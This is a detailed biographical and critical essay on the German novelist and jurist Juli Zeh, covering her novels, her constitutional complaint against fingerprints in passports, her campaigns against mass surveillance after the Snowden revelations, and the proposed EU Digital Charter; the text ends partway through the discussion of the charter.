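# Juli Zeh: novelist, jurist and constitutional judge

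## Training in law and literature, and the first novels (1990s to 2007)

Juli Zeh, born in Bonn in 1974, is a German novelist and lawyer. She holds a doctorate in international law, has campaigned against state and corporate surveillance, and became an honorary judge at the Constitutional Court of the state of Brandenburg in January 2019. In the critical companion *Juli Zeh*, Chronister, Klocke and Richter (2024) count her among Germany's bestselling and most controversial authors and note that schools and universities in Germany and abroad teach her books.

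Zeh's legal training matters because the questions she raises about surveillance are largely legal ones, such as how much power a state may hold over a person and which court can stop it. She could also take such arguments to court, as she later did with a complaint about biometric passports. Germans call writers with her background *Dichterjuristen*, or poet-jurists. Arnold (2014), in *Zur Beziehung zwischen Literatur und Recht in der deutschsprachigen Gegenwartsliteratur*, places her in a line from Goethe and Kleist to Kafka, with Bernhard Schlink and Ferdinand von Schirach among her contemporaries.

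### Two courses of study

Zeh studied law in Passau and Leipzig from 1993 to 1998, according to Rowohlt Theaterverlag's *Juli Zeh*. In 1996, before her law examination, she also enrolled at the German Literature Institute Leipzig, where Leipzig University teaches creative writing as a degree subject. She finished there in 2000. Traduki's *Juli Zeh* also mentions stays in Kraków, in Sarajevo and at the United Nations in New York.

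Zeh passed the first of Germany's two state law examinations in 1998 with the best result in Saxony, according to The Swiss Times' *German bestselling author Juli Zeh turns 50* (2024), and the second in 2003. The first examination ends the university course and admits graduates to about two years of practical training in courts, prosecutors' offices, public administration and law firms. Judges, prosecutors and attorneys must also pass the second, which comes at the end of that training. Graduates who pass only the first can still take other legal jobs, for example in a company.

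Her other degrees give her no such licence. She has an LLM, a postgraduate law degree, in the law of European integration, and a doctorate, an academic qualification that counts mainly in universities. The Literature Institute's degree gives its holder no professional rights. It can lead to teaching, and Zeh has taught at the institute, according to Penguin Random House's *Juli Zeh*.

The Swiss Times reports that Zeh turned down a post as a judge in order to write, because she did not have time for both. "I really wanted to have a literary life as well," she told *Der Spiegel*. Such a post requires the second examination, so the offer probably came in 2003 or later, by which time she had published a prize-winning novel and a travel book.

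She had by then made fun of this sort of education. In a 2002 essay, which Zeh (2006) reprinted in *Alles auf dem Rasen*, two students called Nina and Nele read law because one can do "all sorts of things" with it. They add second degrees and postgraduate courses, do internships in the world's centres of power and talk at parties about the eastward enlargement of the European Union. They hide from their parents and themselves that none of this is helping them choose a career. Their record clearly resembles Zeh's own. Her first legal book, also from 2002, was *Recht auf Beitritt?* ("A right to join?"), on the claims that candidate states might have against the European Union.

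### Bosnia, Kosovo and the doctorate

Zeh received her doctorate from Saarland University in Saarbrücken only in 2010, but its subject goes back to her years of training. The dissertation's title, as given in the journal review *Juli Zeh, Das Übergangsrecht* (2011), translates as "Transitional law: on law-making by transitional administrations, with UNMIK in Kosovo and the OHR in Bosnia and Herzegovina as examples". UNMIK is the United Nations mission that took over the government of Kosovo after NATO's war against Serbia in 1999. The Dayton peace agreement of 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia, created the Office of the High Representative (OHR). The High Representative acts for the states involved in the peace process, not for the UN.

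Two years later Zeh set out the problem for general readers in *Die Diktatur der Demokraten* ("The dictatorship of the democrats", 2012). A few foreign officials arrive in a country whose parliament and government do not exist yet, or do not work as the officials think they should. Somebody has to decide who owns a returning refugee's house and which judges keep their posts, so the mission decides. In Bosnia, the peace agreement gave the High Representative tasks but no express powers, and the first legislation came two years after the office opened. The holders of the office then gradually built up a comprehensive power to make law. In Kosovo, the UN's Special Representative held sole and final executive and legislative authority.

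In Zeh's long and slightly comic list of powers, one such official can issue a criminal code in place of parliament, hand out telephone codes and mobile-phone licences, privatise state companies, remove a president from office, and replace a constitutional court's judgment with his own. No court reviews any of it, and Zeh writes that Montesquieu, the theorist of the separation of powers, would weep.

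The mission's decrees are hard for a lawyer to classify. Domestic law can come only from a domestic source, so they are not Bosnian or Kosovan law. International law applies between states or to states, not inside the legal order of a single state, so they do not seem to be international law either. Yet everyone in the country has to obey them. Zeh asks whether a decree overrides a local statute or even the local constitution, which court could strike it down, and whether it lapses when the mission goes home. She objects to the method, because people sent to build a democracy were governing without a democratic mandate or any separation of powers. She would later object to security policy at home on similar grounds, that a good purpose was standing in for legal control.

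She had travelled through one of these countries, Bosnia, in 2001, while a High Representative was in office. She published a travel book about the trip, *Die Stille ist ein Geräusch* ("Silence is a sound"), in 2002. Her interest in the region lasted, though that does not make the trip fieldwork for the thesis she finished nine years later. *Alles auf dem Rasen* includes a political essay on Kosovo and a travel essay on Sarajevo.

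### *Adler und Engel* (2001)

Zeh's first novel, *Adler und Engel*, came out in the same year as the Bosnian journey, and an English translation, *Eagles and Angels*, followed in 2003. The narrator, Max Cooper, is a successful lawyer in his early thirties. Kirkus Reviews' *Eagles and Angels* places him in an international law firm in Vienna, while the novelist Emily Perkins, in The Independent's *Eagles and Angels by Juli Zeh, trans. Christine Slenczka*, describes him as a UN lawyer who specialises in the Balkans. His girlfriend, Jessie, has shot herself while on the phone to him, and the shot has left him deaf in one ear. Desperate and high on cocaine, he calls a radio host named Clara. She wants his story for her psychology dissertation, and according to Publishers Weekly's *Eagles and Angels*, he agrees to record it in exchange for a place to stay. Clara then takes him from Leipzig back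 to Vienna to find out why Jessie died.

The story Max tells begins at school, when Jessie's father and brother, leading figures in a drug-smuggling ring, introduced him and his roommate Shershah, the estranged son of an Iranian diplomat, to cocaine. Years later Jessie came back into Max's life, bringing him back into contact with her family's smuggling business. In *Die Übel unserer Zeit*, Guarda links these private disasters to the Balkan wars of the 1990s and their entanglement with organised crime and corruption.

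The book presents international law as an occupation for clever people and as a failure. Guarda observes that international justice seems to ignore the violence around the characters, who are all comfortably off and behave just as brutally on a smaller scale. Perkins finds that the novel ties Max's decline to European expansion and drug trafficking. Zeh was dealing with these subjects as a lawyer in the same years, writing on accession to the European Union. In the novel she gave this expertise to a man who believes that only power over others relieves the boredom of life.

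Perkins admired the structure and Zeh's tight control of Max's inner world, and found "white-hot rage" underneath the drugs. She also thought that squalid details, such as flies and naked light bulbs, distracted the reader from a confident and complicated plot. That matters because the novel develops its politics through the plot, and a reader who gives up on Max never reaches the part about the war.

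The novel won the Deutscher Bücherpreis for best debut in 2002, as World Literature Today's *Juli Zeh* correctly states. Several publishers' and agencies' pages, including those of Penguin Random House and Rowohlt Theaterverlag, call this the German Book Prize, but that is a different award, the Deutscher Buchpreis, which had its first winner in 2005. Traduki counts 29 languages for the novel. It is often said to exist in 35, but dtv's *Juli Zeh* gives that figure for her books as a whole.

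### Rules and guilt in *Spieltrieb* and *Schilf*

In *Spieltrieb* (2004; "Gaming instinct"), Zeh turned from writing about international law to a story set at a private school in Bonn. Two very clever pupils, Ada and Alev, call themselves great-grandchildren of the nihilists, meaning that they have no values to lose. Alev has been reading *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's book on game theory, and wants to try out the prisoner's dilemma on real people.

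This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Arnold sets out the version that Alev gives in the novel. A judge makes the same offer to two prisoners who cannot talk to each other. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets five years. If both stay silent, each gets two years, and if both confess, each gets four. Confessing is better for each prisoner whatever the other does, since it means no years instead of two, or four instead of five. But if both reason this way, they serve eight years in total, compared with four if both stay silent.

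Alev casts Ada and their teacher Smutek as the prisoners and himself as the master of the game. He and Ada compromise Smutek, then blackmail him with recordings to keep him playing. The experiment fails because Ada and Smutek talk to each other and turn against Alev, options that the payoff table leaves out. When Alev announces that the game is over, Smutek beats him badly enough to put him in hospital, and the case goes to court.

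In an interview that Arnold quotes, Zeh describes the legal content of the book. She says that two or three people living together are the smallest possible system, and that the rules they set one another can only be rules of a game. In her view, individuals start to behave like players when they stop believing in a legal order above them.

The judge in the case, whose colleagues call her Cold Sophie, opens and closes *Spieltrieb*. She has just given her verdict and wants to use the court's holidays to write down what happened in full. This is a good account of why a lawyer might want to write fiction. A judgment includes only the facts relevant to the statute, while the novel has room for the rest and runs to more than eight hundred pages in paperback. Sophie also doubts that law can be just, because it consists of statutes, statutes consist of words, and words cannot be just. She asks how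 a rule written for countless possible cases could do justice to a single one.

Critics disagree about the ending. Arnold stresses the despair of the judge, who searches herself for a judgment and finds none. Guarda puts more weight on the verdict. Smutek goes free and Alev receives a six-month suspended sentence for extortion, coercion and sexual abuse, which Guarda takes as a condemnation of Alev's view of the world. That conclusion is weakened by Alev's appeal, which is still undecided when the book ends. Guarda also concedes that the characters argue so philosophically that readers struggle to identify with them, and that Zeh cared more about the theme than about the characters.

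*Schilf* (2007; in English *Dark Matter*, or *In Free Fall* in the United States) is a crime novel. A physics professor learns that he must kill a man to get his kidnapped son back, and a detective, Schilf, has to work out what happened. German criminal law separates the wrongfulness of an act from the guilt of the person who commits it. It can excuse someone who breaks the law because that is the only way to save a close relative's life. A plot of this kind tests that distinction. In *Juli Zeh*, a journal issue edited by Preußer (2023), Christina Rossi discusses Zeh as a poet-jurist, using *Schilf* as her example. The same issue includes a fragment of "Mitternacht", an unfinished novel of about eight hundred pages that Zeh worked on from about 2000 to 2008.

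### A political essayist before the campaigns

During these years Zeh also wrote for newspapers and magazines. *Alles auf dem Rasen* ("Everything on the lawn", 2006) collects thirty pieces from 2000 to 2005, grouped under politics, society, law, writing and travel. One began as the speech she gave in January 2004 when she accepted the Ernst Toller Prize, which honoured the political commitment of her books. According to Guarda's summary, Zeh argued that literature has a responsibility to fill the gaps that journalism creates.

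Of Zeh's essays from this period, one from 2005 most clearly foreshadows her later work. Franz Müntefering, then chairman of the Social Democrats, had compared financial investors to locusts, and a national dispute about capitalism followed. Zeh thought that neither side knew what it wanted. She proposed drawing a square divided into left and right, and argued that the dispute cut across both halves. Relabelling the halves "freedom" and "security", she argued, would make the camps easier to tell apart.

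She then applied the test to other disputes of the day: the fight against terrorism and data protection, software patents and open source, health policy and control over one's own body, and the right to die. In each she saw a conflict between individual freedom and the security and control provided by the state. She wrote that the two values complete, limit and to some extent exclude each other, and that it was time for a new balance between them. She also asked what had become of basic rights if people now believed that the state needed protection from its citizens, rather than the citizens from the state.

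## The passport complaint, Corpus Delicti and the case against the security state (2007 to 2012)

According to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association that campaigns for data protection, Zeh filed a constitutional complaint on 28 January 2008 against the biometric passport, whose chip stores a facial image and fingerprints. She was asking the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe to find that the state had violated her basic rights. She also wrote about surveillance. In 2009 she turned her 2007 play about a state that monitors its citizens' bodies into the novel *Corpus Delicti*, and she and the writer Ilija Trojanow published *Angriff auf die Freiheit* ("Attack on freedom"), a polemic against the security policy of the time.

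### The complaint against the biometric passport

The German parliament had amended the Passport Act in July 2007 to carry out an EU regulation of December 2004. Zeh wanted the court to declare two of the amended provisions void. According to *Zur Verfassungsmäßigkeit der Einführung biometrischer Merkmale in Reisepässe* (Zeh, 2008), an interview with a law journal, these provisions require every passport to have a chip that holds the photograph, the fingerprints, a note of which fingers they come from and details of the quality of the prints. Officials must take the prints in a way that suits electronic processing.

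She relied on Articles 1 and 2 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which protect human dignity and the free development of the personality, and on Article 12, which protects the freedom to choose and practise an occupation. In a 1983 ruling on the national census, the Constitutional Court had derived from Articles 1 and 2 a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide who collects and uses their data. The state can restrict this right only by a law that serves a legitimate purpose and goes no further than necessary.

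Zeh objected on practical grounds that someone with suitable equipment could read the chip without permission, and that once border officials outside the EU had scanned a passport, their government would have the traveller's biometric data and could do what it liked with it. She also objected on principle that police take fingerprints from suspects, so a state that takes them from everybody places the whole population under suspicion.

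This argument predated the law. In 2002 the Humanistische Union, a civil-liberties association, had cited a Federal Administrative Court judgment against routinely taking police identification records from people who had done nothing suspicious. The judges had added that a comprehensive registration of citizens would contradict the principles of a free state under the rule of law. The association also recalled a criminologist's handbook of 1904 that proposed recording all men over the age of twenty, a proposal that failed. A passport differs from a police file, however, because the holder keeps it, and European judges later gave this difference considerable weight.

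Zeh also argued that the fingerprints were useless. She said that forgery had not been a problem with the old passports, and that no country outside the EU, not even the United States, demanded the new ones. This was true of the fingerprints, but by then the United States did expect newly issued passports to have a chip with a photograph if the holder wanted to enter without a visa. She added that terrorists had so far not used forged passports, and that suicide bombers do not care whether anyone identifies them. When her interviewer suggested that the data might help the police solve crimes afterwards, as cameras in public squares do, she replied that nobody had yet explained to her how a fingerprint in a passport would do that.

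He also put to her the saying that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. Zeh answered that privacy does not depend on having something to hide, and that the institutions with power over people, rather than the people themselves, decide what counts as something to hide. This is her best argument in the interview, because it holds even if one trusts the present government. A harmless fact already on file can become incriminating when the rules change. She weakened the argument by adding that the mentality of Germans was coming close to that of people in totalitarian systems, and she offered no evidence for this beyond the popularity of the saying.

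In the complaint, Zeh also objected to how the law had come about. She argued that when governments expect their own parliaments to reject a plan, they can pursue it in Brussels, where ministers meet other ministers, and parliaments must then carry out what the ministers agree. Her thesis on Bosnia and Kosovo dealt with a more extreme form of this problem. She blamed Otto Schily, the interior minister until 2005. According to the Chaos Computer Club, her complaint noted that he had joined the supervisory board of a biometrics company after leaving office. That appointment is weak evidence of his motives as minister, and her constitutional argument does not depend on it.

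### Why the fingerprints stayed

The complaint did not get fingerprints removed from passports, and its weakness had been clear from the start. In a line of decisions beginning with one known as *Solange II* ("as long as"), the Constitutional Court had said it would not test German rules against the Basic Law where EU law required them, as long as the EU itself protected basic rights to a broadly equivalent standard. Zeh's interviewer pointed out that the court would have to revise these leading decisions to hear her case at all. Zeh hoped it would. She said the court had begun to take data protection very seriously in several recent judgments, while the EU did not yet have a comparable feeling for it. She was probably thinking of a February 2008 ruling in which the court limited secret police searches of computers and recognised a new basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT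 systems.

The provisions were still in force ten years later, when another citizen tried to obtain a passport without biometric data. *Passausstellung ohne biometrische Daten; Bindungswirkung der Entscheidungen des EuGH* (2018), an order by Germany's highest administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, explains why German judges could not help. The EU regulation obliges member states to store a facial image and two fingerprints. Because the German parliament had no discretion, judges do not review the Passport Act against the Basic Law. If they doubt that the regulation respects basic rights, they must ask the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer binds them. The Constitutional Court declined to hear this citizen's complaint in October 2018. This is awkward for Zeh's argument, because the lack of real parliamentary choice she had objected to in the European route was what prevented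 German judges from testing the law against the German constitution.

By then the Court of Justice of the European Union had ruled on the question in a different case, *Michael Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (2013). Schwarz, a lawyer, had gone to court because the city of Bochum would not issue him a passport without taking his fingerprints. An administrative court in Gelsenkirchen referred the case to Luxembourg in May 2012, and the judgment followed on 17 October 2013. According to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's summary, the judges held that the EU had the power to regulate passports because border guards use them to check identities at its external borders. The Council had not consulted the European Parliament properly in 2004, but an amending regulation that both adopted in 2009 had corrected this. The judges found that taking and storing fingerprints interferes with private life and the protection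 of personal data, but that the interference is justified because it is a suitable and necessary way to prevent the fraudulent use of passports, with enough safeguards against abuse. Authorities may store the prints only in the passport itself, not centrally, and may use them only to prevent illegal entry.

The judges relied on preventing fraud, so they hardly needed the argument about terrorism, which Zeh had attacked effectively. Her reply that forgery was rare addressed only half of the fraud problem. Someone can also use the genuine passport of a person they resemble, and a fingerprint can expose this where a photograph may not. The digital-rights group Digitalcourage later told the German parliament, in its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit* (2020), that the federal police recorded an average of 360 forged or altered German travel documents a year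 from 2010 to 2019, including visas and residence permits. Zeh was right that forgery was rare, but these figures do not show how often people used a lookalike's genuine passport.

Her doubts about Europe have held up less well. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which contains an explicit right to data protection, was not yet binding in 2008. It became binding in December 2009, and in April 2014 the Court of Justice relied on it to annul the EU directive requiring telephone and internet companies to store customers' connection data.

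At the end of the interview, Zeh predicted that unless people resisted, a Europe-wide database would hold every citizen's fingerprints within a few years. No such database exists. Parliament had ruled out central storage in the German Passport Act in 2007, and the Luxembourg judges treated the absence of a central collection as a safeguard. But a 2019 EU regulation made fingerprints compulsory on identity cards too, and Germany has required them on new cards since August 2021. Digitalcourage said this would affect up to 370 million people and objected, like Zeh, that it placed everyone under general suspicion. The German government's main reason was that a fingerprint saves a slow inquiry with other authorities when an official doubts that the photograph shows the person at the counter.

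### *Corpus Delicti*: a state that means well

Zeh wrote *Corpus Delicti* for the stage in 2007, the year of the new Passport Act, and turned it into a novel two years later. Its subtitle, *Ein Prozess*, can mean a trial or a process, and the English translation is titled *The Method*. The story is set in Germany in 2057, where a health dictatorship has replaced democracy. The official doctrine is called the METHOD.

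The doctrine starts from the premise that everybody wants to be healthy, which few people would dispute. It concludes that a state that guarantees health is doing what everybody wants, and that the good of the individual can never conflict with the good of all. It counts anyone who does not strive for health as already ill, and so treats opposition as a symptom of illness rather than an opinion.

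To keep its promise, the state has to monitor its citizens' health. They have a chip in the upper arm, send in reports on their sleep and diet, test their blood and urine at home and complete a fixed amount of exercise. Tobacco is illegal, and a central agency matches couples according to their immune systems. Citizens' duty to the community to stay healthy includes a duty to prove it, so failing to send in a report is an offence even for someone who is well.

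Mia Holl, a 34-year-old biologist, gets into trouble after her brother Moritz kills himself in prison. He was held for the murder of a young woman because his DNA matched the traces on her body, but he insisted that he was innocent. Mia trusts the METHOD and, as a scientist, the DNA test, but she also trusts her brother and cannot reconcile the two. She stops exercising and sending reports because she wants to be alone with her grief. The court first offers her help, then begins to punish her when she keeps refusing it and smokes a cigarette. Her story illustrates Zeh's point about the saying that honest people need not worry, since Mia supports the state and has done nothing she would want to conceal, yet its institutions turn her grief into a court case.

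Her lawyer, Lutz Rosentreter, has a private reason to hate the system, which forbids him to live with the woman he loves. He finds out that Moritz had leukaemia as a child and received a bone-marrow transplant. After such a transplant the patient's blood carries the donor's DNA, so the profile that the authorities held for Moritz also matched the donor, who had committed the murder. The laboratory's work was correct, but the assumption that a profile belongs to only one person was wrong.

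The METHOD cannot reopen the case and apologise, as an ordinary court could, because its right to rule rests on the claim that it does not err, and one admitted mistake would cast doubt on every other conviction. So the state prosecutes Mia instead. Heinrich Kramer, its most gifted propagandist, presents her as the head of a conspiracy, and a talk-show host testifies that she and her brother founded a resistance group. The court sentences her to be frozen indefinitely. Zeh puts this verdict at the beginning of the book, so readers already know the result as they watch the court reach it. At the last moment the state pardons Mia, which deprives its opponents of a martyr.

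Zeh took some of the names from the history of witch trials. The historical Heinrich Kramer wrote a manual for witch-hunters in the fifteenth century, and Maria Holl was accused of witchcraft. The name Sophie comes from Zeh's own work. Richter (2016), in *Echoes and Oscillations*, points out that the judge in *Spieltrieb* is also called Sophie. Unlike her sceptical namesake, the Sophie of *Corpus Delicti* believes in her system. She makes decisions that help Mia, and loses her post.

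Richter argues that Zeh uses realistic writing to tie her invented world closely to her readers' own, and he finds the loss of privacy in both her fiction and her essays. German reviewers compared the novel to Ray Bradbury and Friedrich Dürrenmatt and praised its construction. But Moritz's innocence weakens the novel as an argument, because the reader never doubts who is wrong. Zeh's objection to the passport would apply just as much to a state whose database was always right, and the novel does not address that harder case after Rosentreter makes his discovery.

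In 2020, when governments restricted daily life to slow the spread of the coronavirus, *Corpus Delicti* found new readers who took it as a comment on the present. Zeh published a companion volume that year, *Fragen zu Corpus Delicti* ("Questions about Corpus Delicti"). The comparison with the pandemic is limited, because German governments were responding to an acute danger with temporary rules that people could challenge in court. There is no epidemic in the novel. The METHOD has all but abolished illness, and it continues measuring because prevention has no natural end. A film version has been announced for 1 October 2026, with Hannah Herzsprung and Damian Hardung as Mia and Moritz (Tischer, 2026, *»Corpus Delicti« von Juli Zeh im Kino*).

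### *Angriff auf die Freiheit*

Zeh wrote the 2009 polemic with Trojanow, who was born in Bulgaria. His family fled political persecution there, according to Common Dreams' *The Banning of NSA Critic and Author Ilija Trojanow* (2013). According to its subtitle, the book attacks "security madness", the surveillance state and the dismantling of civil rights. Trojanow described the book in similar terms in a later Eurozine essay, *Security versus freedom*, and added that the security in question is an illusion.

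The argument is roughly that governments ask for new powers and promise protection from terrorism in return. The powers do little against terrorists, who are few and can adapt, but they create a system that records everybody else. Basic rights exist to protect citizens from the state, and each new power weakens those rights a little. Citizens therefore give up freedom for protection they do not receive.

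This goes further than Zeh's 2005 essay, in which she still called for a new balance between freedom and security. If the security is an illusion, there is nothing to balance freedom against, and the measures only reduce it.

There was plenty of material in German politics. From January 2008 telephone companies had to keep records of who had called whom and store them for six months, and internet companies soon had to keep connection data too. That autumn the tax authorities sent every resident a permanent identification number. In March 2010 the Constitutional Court declared the rules on storing connection data void. The decision supports the book's view that parliament had gone too far, but it is also evidence against the gloomier view that civil rights were crumbling, since a court had enforced them against the government.

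Critics often accused Zeh and Trojanow of exaggeration and hysteria, as Trojanow recalls. The critics had a case, because the terrorist threat was real. In July 2006 two men left suitcase bombs on regional trains in western Germany, which failed to explode only because they were badly built. In September 2007 the police arrested a group who were preparing car bombs in the Sauerland region. After the train plot, investigators published pictures from the cameras at Cologne station and caught one of the men soon afterwards. The state has a duty to protect life as well as liberty, and here surveillance had plainly helped. The example counts against any general claim that surveillance brings no security, though it does not justify fingerprints in passports.

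Trojanow replied in Eurozine after the American contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much of the world's communication the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting. He wrote that nobody disputed the existence of mass surveillance any longer, and he put the number of people under NSA surveillance at between three and four billion. This is a strong answer on the scale of surveillance, and critics who had called the book paranoid about that were wrong. It does not show that the threat of terrorism was small, or that German ministers wanted a surveillance state. A foreign intelligence service also ran the largest programmes, and neither the Basic Law nor a complaint in Karlsruhe could bind it. By September 2013 Zeh was addressing her protest to Chancellor Angela Merkel instead, in an open letter that Trojanow was among the first to sign.

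## The campaign after Snowden, the Digital Charter and a wider readership (2013 to 2018)

In June 2013 journalists began publishing documents from Edward Snowden. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk and obtaining emails, chats and files from large American internet companies through a programme called PRISM. They also showed that the British agency GCHQ was tapping the fibre-optic cables that carry international internet traffic.

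Zeh publicly asked what the German government was doing about foreign intelligence agencies, which she could not challenge at the constitutional court in Karlsruhe as she had challenged the biometric passport.

### The letter to Angela Merkel

Her open letter to the chancellor appeared on 25 July 2013 in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) and on the petition site change.org. According to Richter, Zeh complained that people could neither control how much of their data the agencies collected nor find out what happened to it. She asked whether the government wanted the NSA to monitor Germans in ways the Basic Law forbids German authorities to use. She described the agencies' access to personal communications as unlimited. This overstated the reach of PRISM, under which the NSA selected individual targets abroad, but was closer to the truth for the British cable taps.

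In the letter, Zeh wrote that the government seemed to be accepting the agencies' conduct *billigend* ("with approval"), a term from criminal law. German courts use it for the weakest form of intent, in which a person foresees a harm and goes ahead anyway, so she was accusing Merkel of something worse than carelessness.

There were grounds for suspicion. A writer in the political monthly Blätter found it hardly credible that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, which reports to the chancellery, had known nothing, since it had long cooperated with the British and the Americans and ran its own interception programme. Zeh could also appeal to the German state's legal duty to protect people's basic rights against others as well as respect them itself. But the courts leave the government wide discretion over how to protect those rights, especially in foreign affairs, which made the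 duty hard to enforce.

In a television comment that Global Voices (2013) translated, Zeh compared the affair to a burglary. A gang is emptying a house while the residents and the property managers watch. The managers demand a full explanation, and the burglars agree, get into their car and drive away. The managers plainly represent the government, but Zeh also blamed the residents.

Merkel had told journalists on 19 July that Germany was not a surveillance state. Her interior minister, Hans-Peter Friedrich, caused outrage that month by ranking security above the other basic rights. In August her chief of staff declared the accusation of blanket spying in Germany settled. In *America* (2013), the novelist Priya Basil, an ally of Zeh's, mocked the government's most visible countermeasure, a low flight by a police helicopter over the American consulate in Frankfurt to photograph the antennae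 on its roof.

On 18 September, four days before the federal election, Zeh and some twenty other writers carried the petition, with 67,407 signatures, to the chancellery in cardboard boxes. In *Wanted* (2013), Bruck reports that Merkel was busy with her campaign and that an unnamed employee came out to collect the boxes. Zeh never received a substantive answer, and Richter could still find none in 2016. Merkel's party won the election easily, so the affair had evidently not lost her much support.

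The boxes carried the slogan "No, you can't", a reversal of Barack Obama's campaign motto. Richter thinks it risked looking superficial beside the detailed letter. Zeh offered a defence of such simplicity in *Treideln*, her Frankfurt lectures on poetics from the same year, arguing that literature aims to be art, while politics cannot do without kitsch because it needs simple symbols and a clear message. She admitted that this had bothered her while she was writing *Angriff auf die Freiheit*, when every plain sentence sounded to her like an unfair generalisation. The slogan worked as publicity, and national television covered the demonstration even though it had only about two dozen participants and such small protests rarely get coverage.

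### The writers' appeal of December 2013

In October 2013 *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA had apparently monitored Merkel's mobile phone. *Authors protest spying* (Cote, 2013) reports that the chancellor then pressed Washington for a no-spy agreement, which she never obtained. Zeh and her colleagues had meanwhile decided to look beyond the German government. On 10 December, International Human Rights Day, 562 writers from 83 countries published an appeal titled "A stand for democracy in the digital age".

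Media Rights Agenda's *Writers Around the World Launch Appeal Against Mass Surveillance* lists seven organisers: Zeh, Trojanow, Basil, Eva Menasse, Janne Teller, Isabel Cole and Josef Haslinger. The United States had refused Trojanow entry that autumn without giving a reason. Five Nobel laureates signed: Orhan Pamuk, J. M. Coetzee, Elfriede Jelinek, Günter Grass and Tomas Tranströmer. Newspapers in about thirty countries published the appeal, although Cote reports that American papers classed it as political advertising and would print it only if paid.

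The writers claimed every citizen's right to have a say in how much of their personal data is collected, stored and processed and by whom, to learn where and why this happens, and to have illegally collected data deleted. They called on the United Nations to adopt a binding convention on digital rights. The Greens printed the full German text in a parliamentary motion, *Die Demokratie verteidigen im digitalen Zeitalter* (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, 2013). The German wording gives people a right to share in the decision about their data, while the English version quoted by EDRi, a European digital-rights network, gives them the stronger right to "determine" how far others may collect it.

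Little of this was new in Europe, where EU and German law already gave people rights to information about their data and to its deletion, with wide exceptions for the secret services. The appeal went further by demanding such rights worldwide, against both governments and companies. Eight days after it appeared, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on privacy in the digital age that Germany and Brazil had introduced. Germany's role counts against the view that its government was wholly passive, though the resolution was not binding and no convention has followed.

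### Data as part of the person

The appeal also contains the campaign's fullest argument for protecting data. Zeh and her fellow organisers began with dignity, which the Basic Law calls inviolable, and wrote that it extends beyond a person's body to letters, conversations and private rooms, and to their digital successors. Zeh pursued the idea in a February 2014 essay for the FAZ, "Schützt den Datenkörper!" ("Protect the data body!").

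The comparison makes sense if one considers that the law forbids a doctor to examine a patient without consent, even if the examination is painless and the patient never finds out. The intrusion itself is wrong, so the patient does not have to prove any further damage. On this view, secretly reading a person's messages and search history is wrong in the same way.

The writers then added a second argument that fits badly with their first, the argument from dignity. They wrote that surveillance is theft because the data belong to us. But owners can sell their property, and people hand over data every day in exchange for free services. In his teaching notes *Digitaler Grundrechtsschutz auf europäischer Ebene* (2019), Towfigh, a law professor, observes that many users hardly think of this as a transaction. If data are property, the companies can point to the terms their users accepted, so the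 talk of theft weakens the case for the stricter law the writers wanted. The argument from dignity supports that law, because if data are more like a body, the law can forbid certain uses even when the user has clicked "agree".

It also conflicts with the 1983 census ruling, in which the Constitutional Court held that nobody has absolute control over "their" data, because information about a person also reflects social reality and cannot belong to that person alone. The record of a telephone call, for example, concerns two people.

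The most original part of the appeal is about prediction. The writers argued that states and internet companies can together forecast all of our behaviour, not just what we buy, and that whoever uses our data in this way steals our free will. Taken literally, both claims are wrong. A friend who correctly guesses what someone will order in a restaurant has not made the choice for them, and no one in 2013 could forecast a person's entire behaviour.

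A better version of the argument concerns what others do with a forecast. A bank that expects a customer to default refuses the loan, so the customer can never show that the forecast was wrong. Nobody has punished or even accused the customer of anything, but the bank has already made a decision against them that should have depended on their conduct. People may also change their behaviour in advance. The judges of 1983 had warned that people who fear that someone is recording unusual behaviour will try not to attract attention, and that this harms democracy as well as the individual. Collecting data can have this effect even if nobody ever looks at it.

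An objection to campaigns of this kind appeared in the FAZ itself. *Big Data oder Wer hat die privaten Daten verraten?* (2014) called the attempt to shield one's private sphere from outside access a very traditional response to the threat of big data. The criticism partly applies to the rights in the appeal. A company can use the records of thousands of similar people to estimate how likely someone is to fall ill or miss a payment, so a customer may receive a worse offer even after deleting every file about themselves. To deal with that, the law has to regulate the decisions that companies and authorities base on data, as well as its collection.

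### The Digital Charter

Zeh's next project, the Digital Charter, did include rules for such decisions. She helped to launch this proposed Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which a group of politicians, academics, journalists and activists published on 30 November 2016 after 14 months of work. The ZEIT-Stiftung, a foundation in Hamburg, supported it, and full-page newspaper advertisements announced it. According to Towfigh, the initiators wanted to start a public discussion rather than present a finished constitutional text, though they wrote the charter in the form of one, with 23 articles.

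The first article of the Digital Charter lists new threats to human dignity, among them artificial intelligence, mass surveillance and the prediction and control of human behaviour. The article on algorithms would give people a right not to be subject to automated decisions that greatly affect their lives. Anyone harmed by such a procedure could demand to see the criteria and have a human decide. Under the article on artificial intelligence, only humans may make ethical decisions, and a person or company must always be responsible for what a self-learning machine does. These rules would have helped the customer who cannot get a loan somewhat, although a human official can also follow a computer's forecast without thinking.

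Lawyers objected above all to the article on freedom of expression. It ruled out censorship, but also required the authorities and the operators of online services to prevent digital incitement, bullying and serious attacks on a person's reputation. A court can punish a defamatory post after it has appeared, but to prevent one, an operator has to check what users write before it is published. That is close to censorship, and on a large platform it would require software that reads everybody's messages, so a charter directed against mass surveillance would have created a reason for more of it.

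Jeanette Hofmann, a political scientist and co-author, admitted in DW's *Controversial EU digital rights charter is food for thought* (2016) that the paragraph was problematic and promised to rework it. She found some of the attacks defamatory and said the critics did not want to see the dilemma that online harassment exists and nobody has an effective remedy.

Another dispute concerned whom the charter should bind. Basic rights traditionally protect citizens against the state, but the drafters made theirs enforceable against private parties as well, with companies such as Facebook and Google in mind, which can decide what millions of people get to read. However, the wording covered every private individual. Someone who runs a small internet forum may delete comments they dislike, which a public authority may not do, and it was unclear how much of that freedom would remain. German courts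 already have a more cautious method, in which they take basic rights into account when interpreting the private law between citizens.

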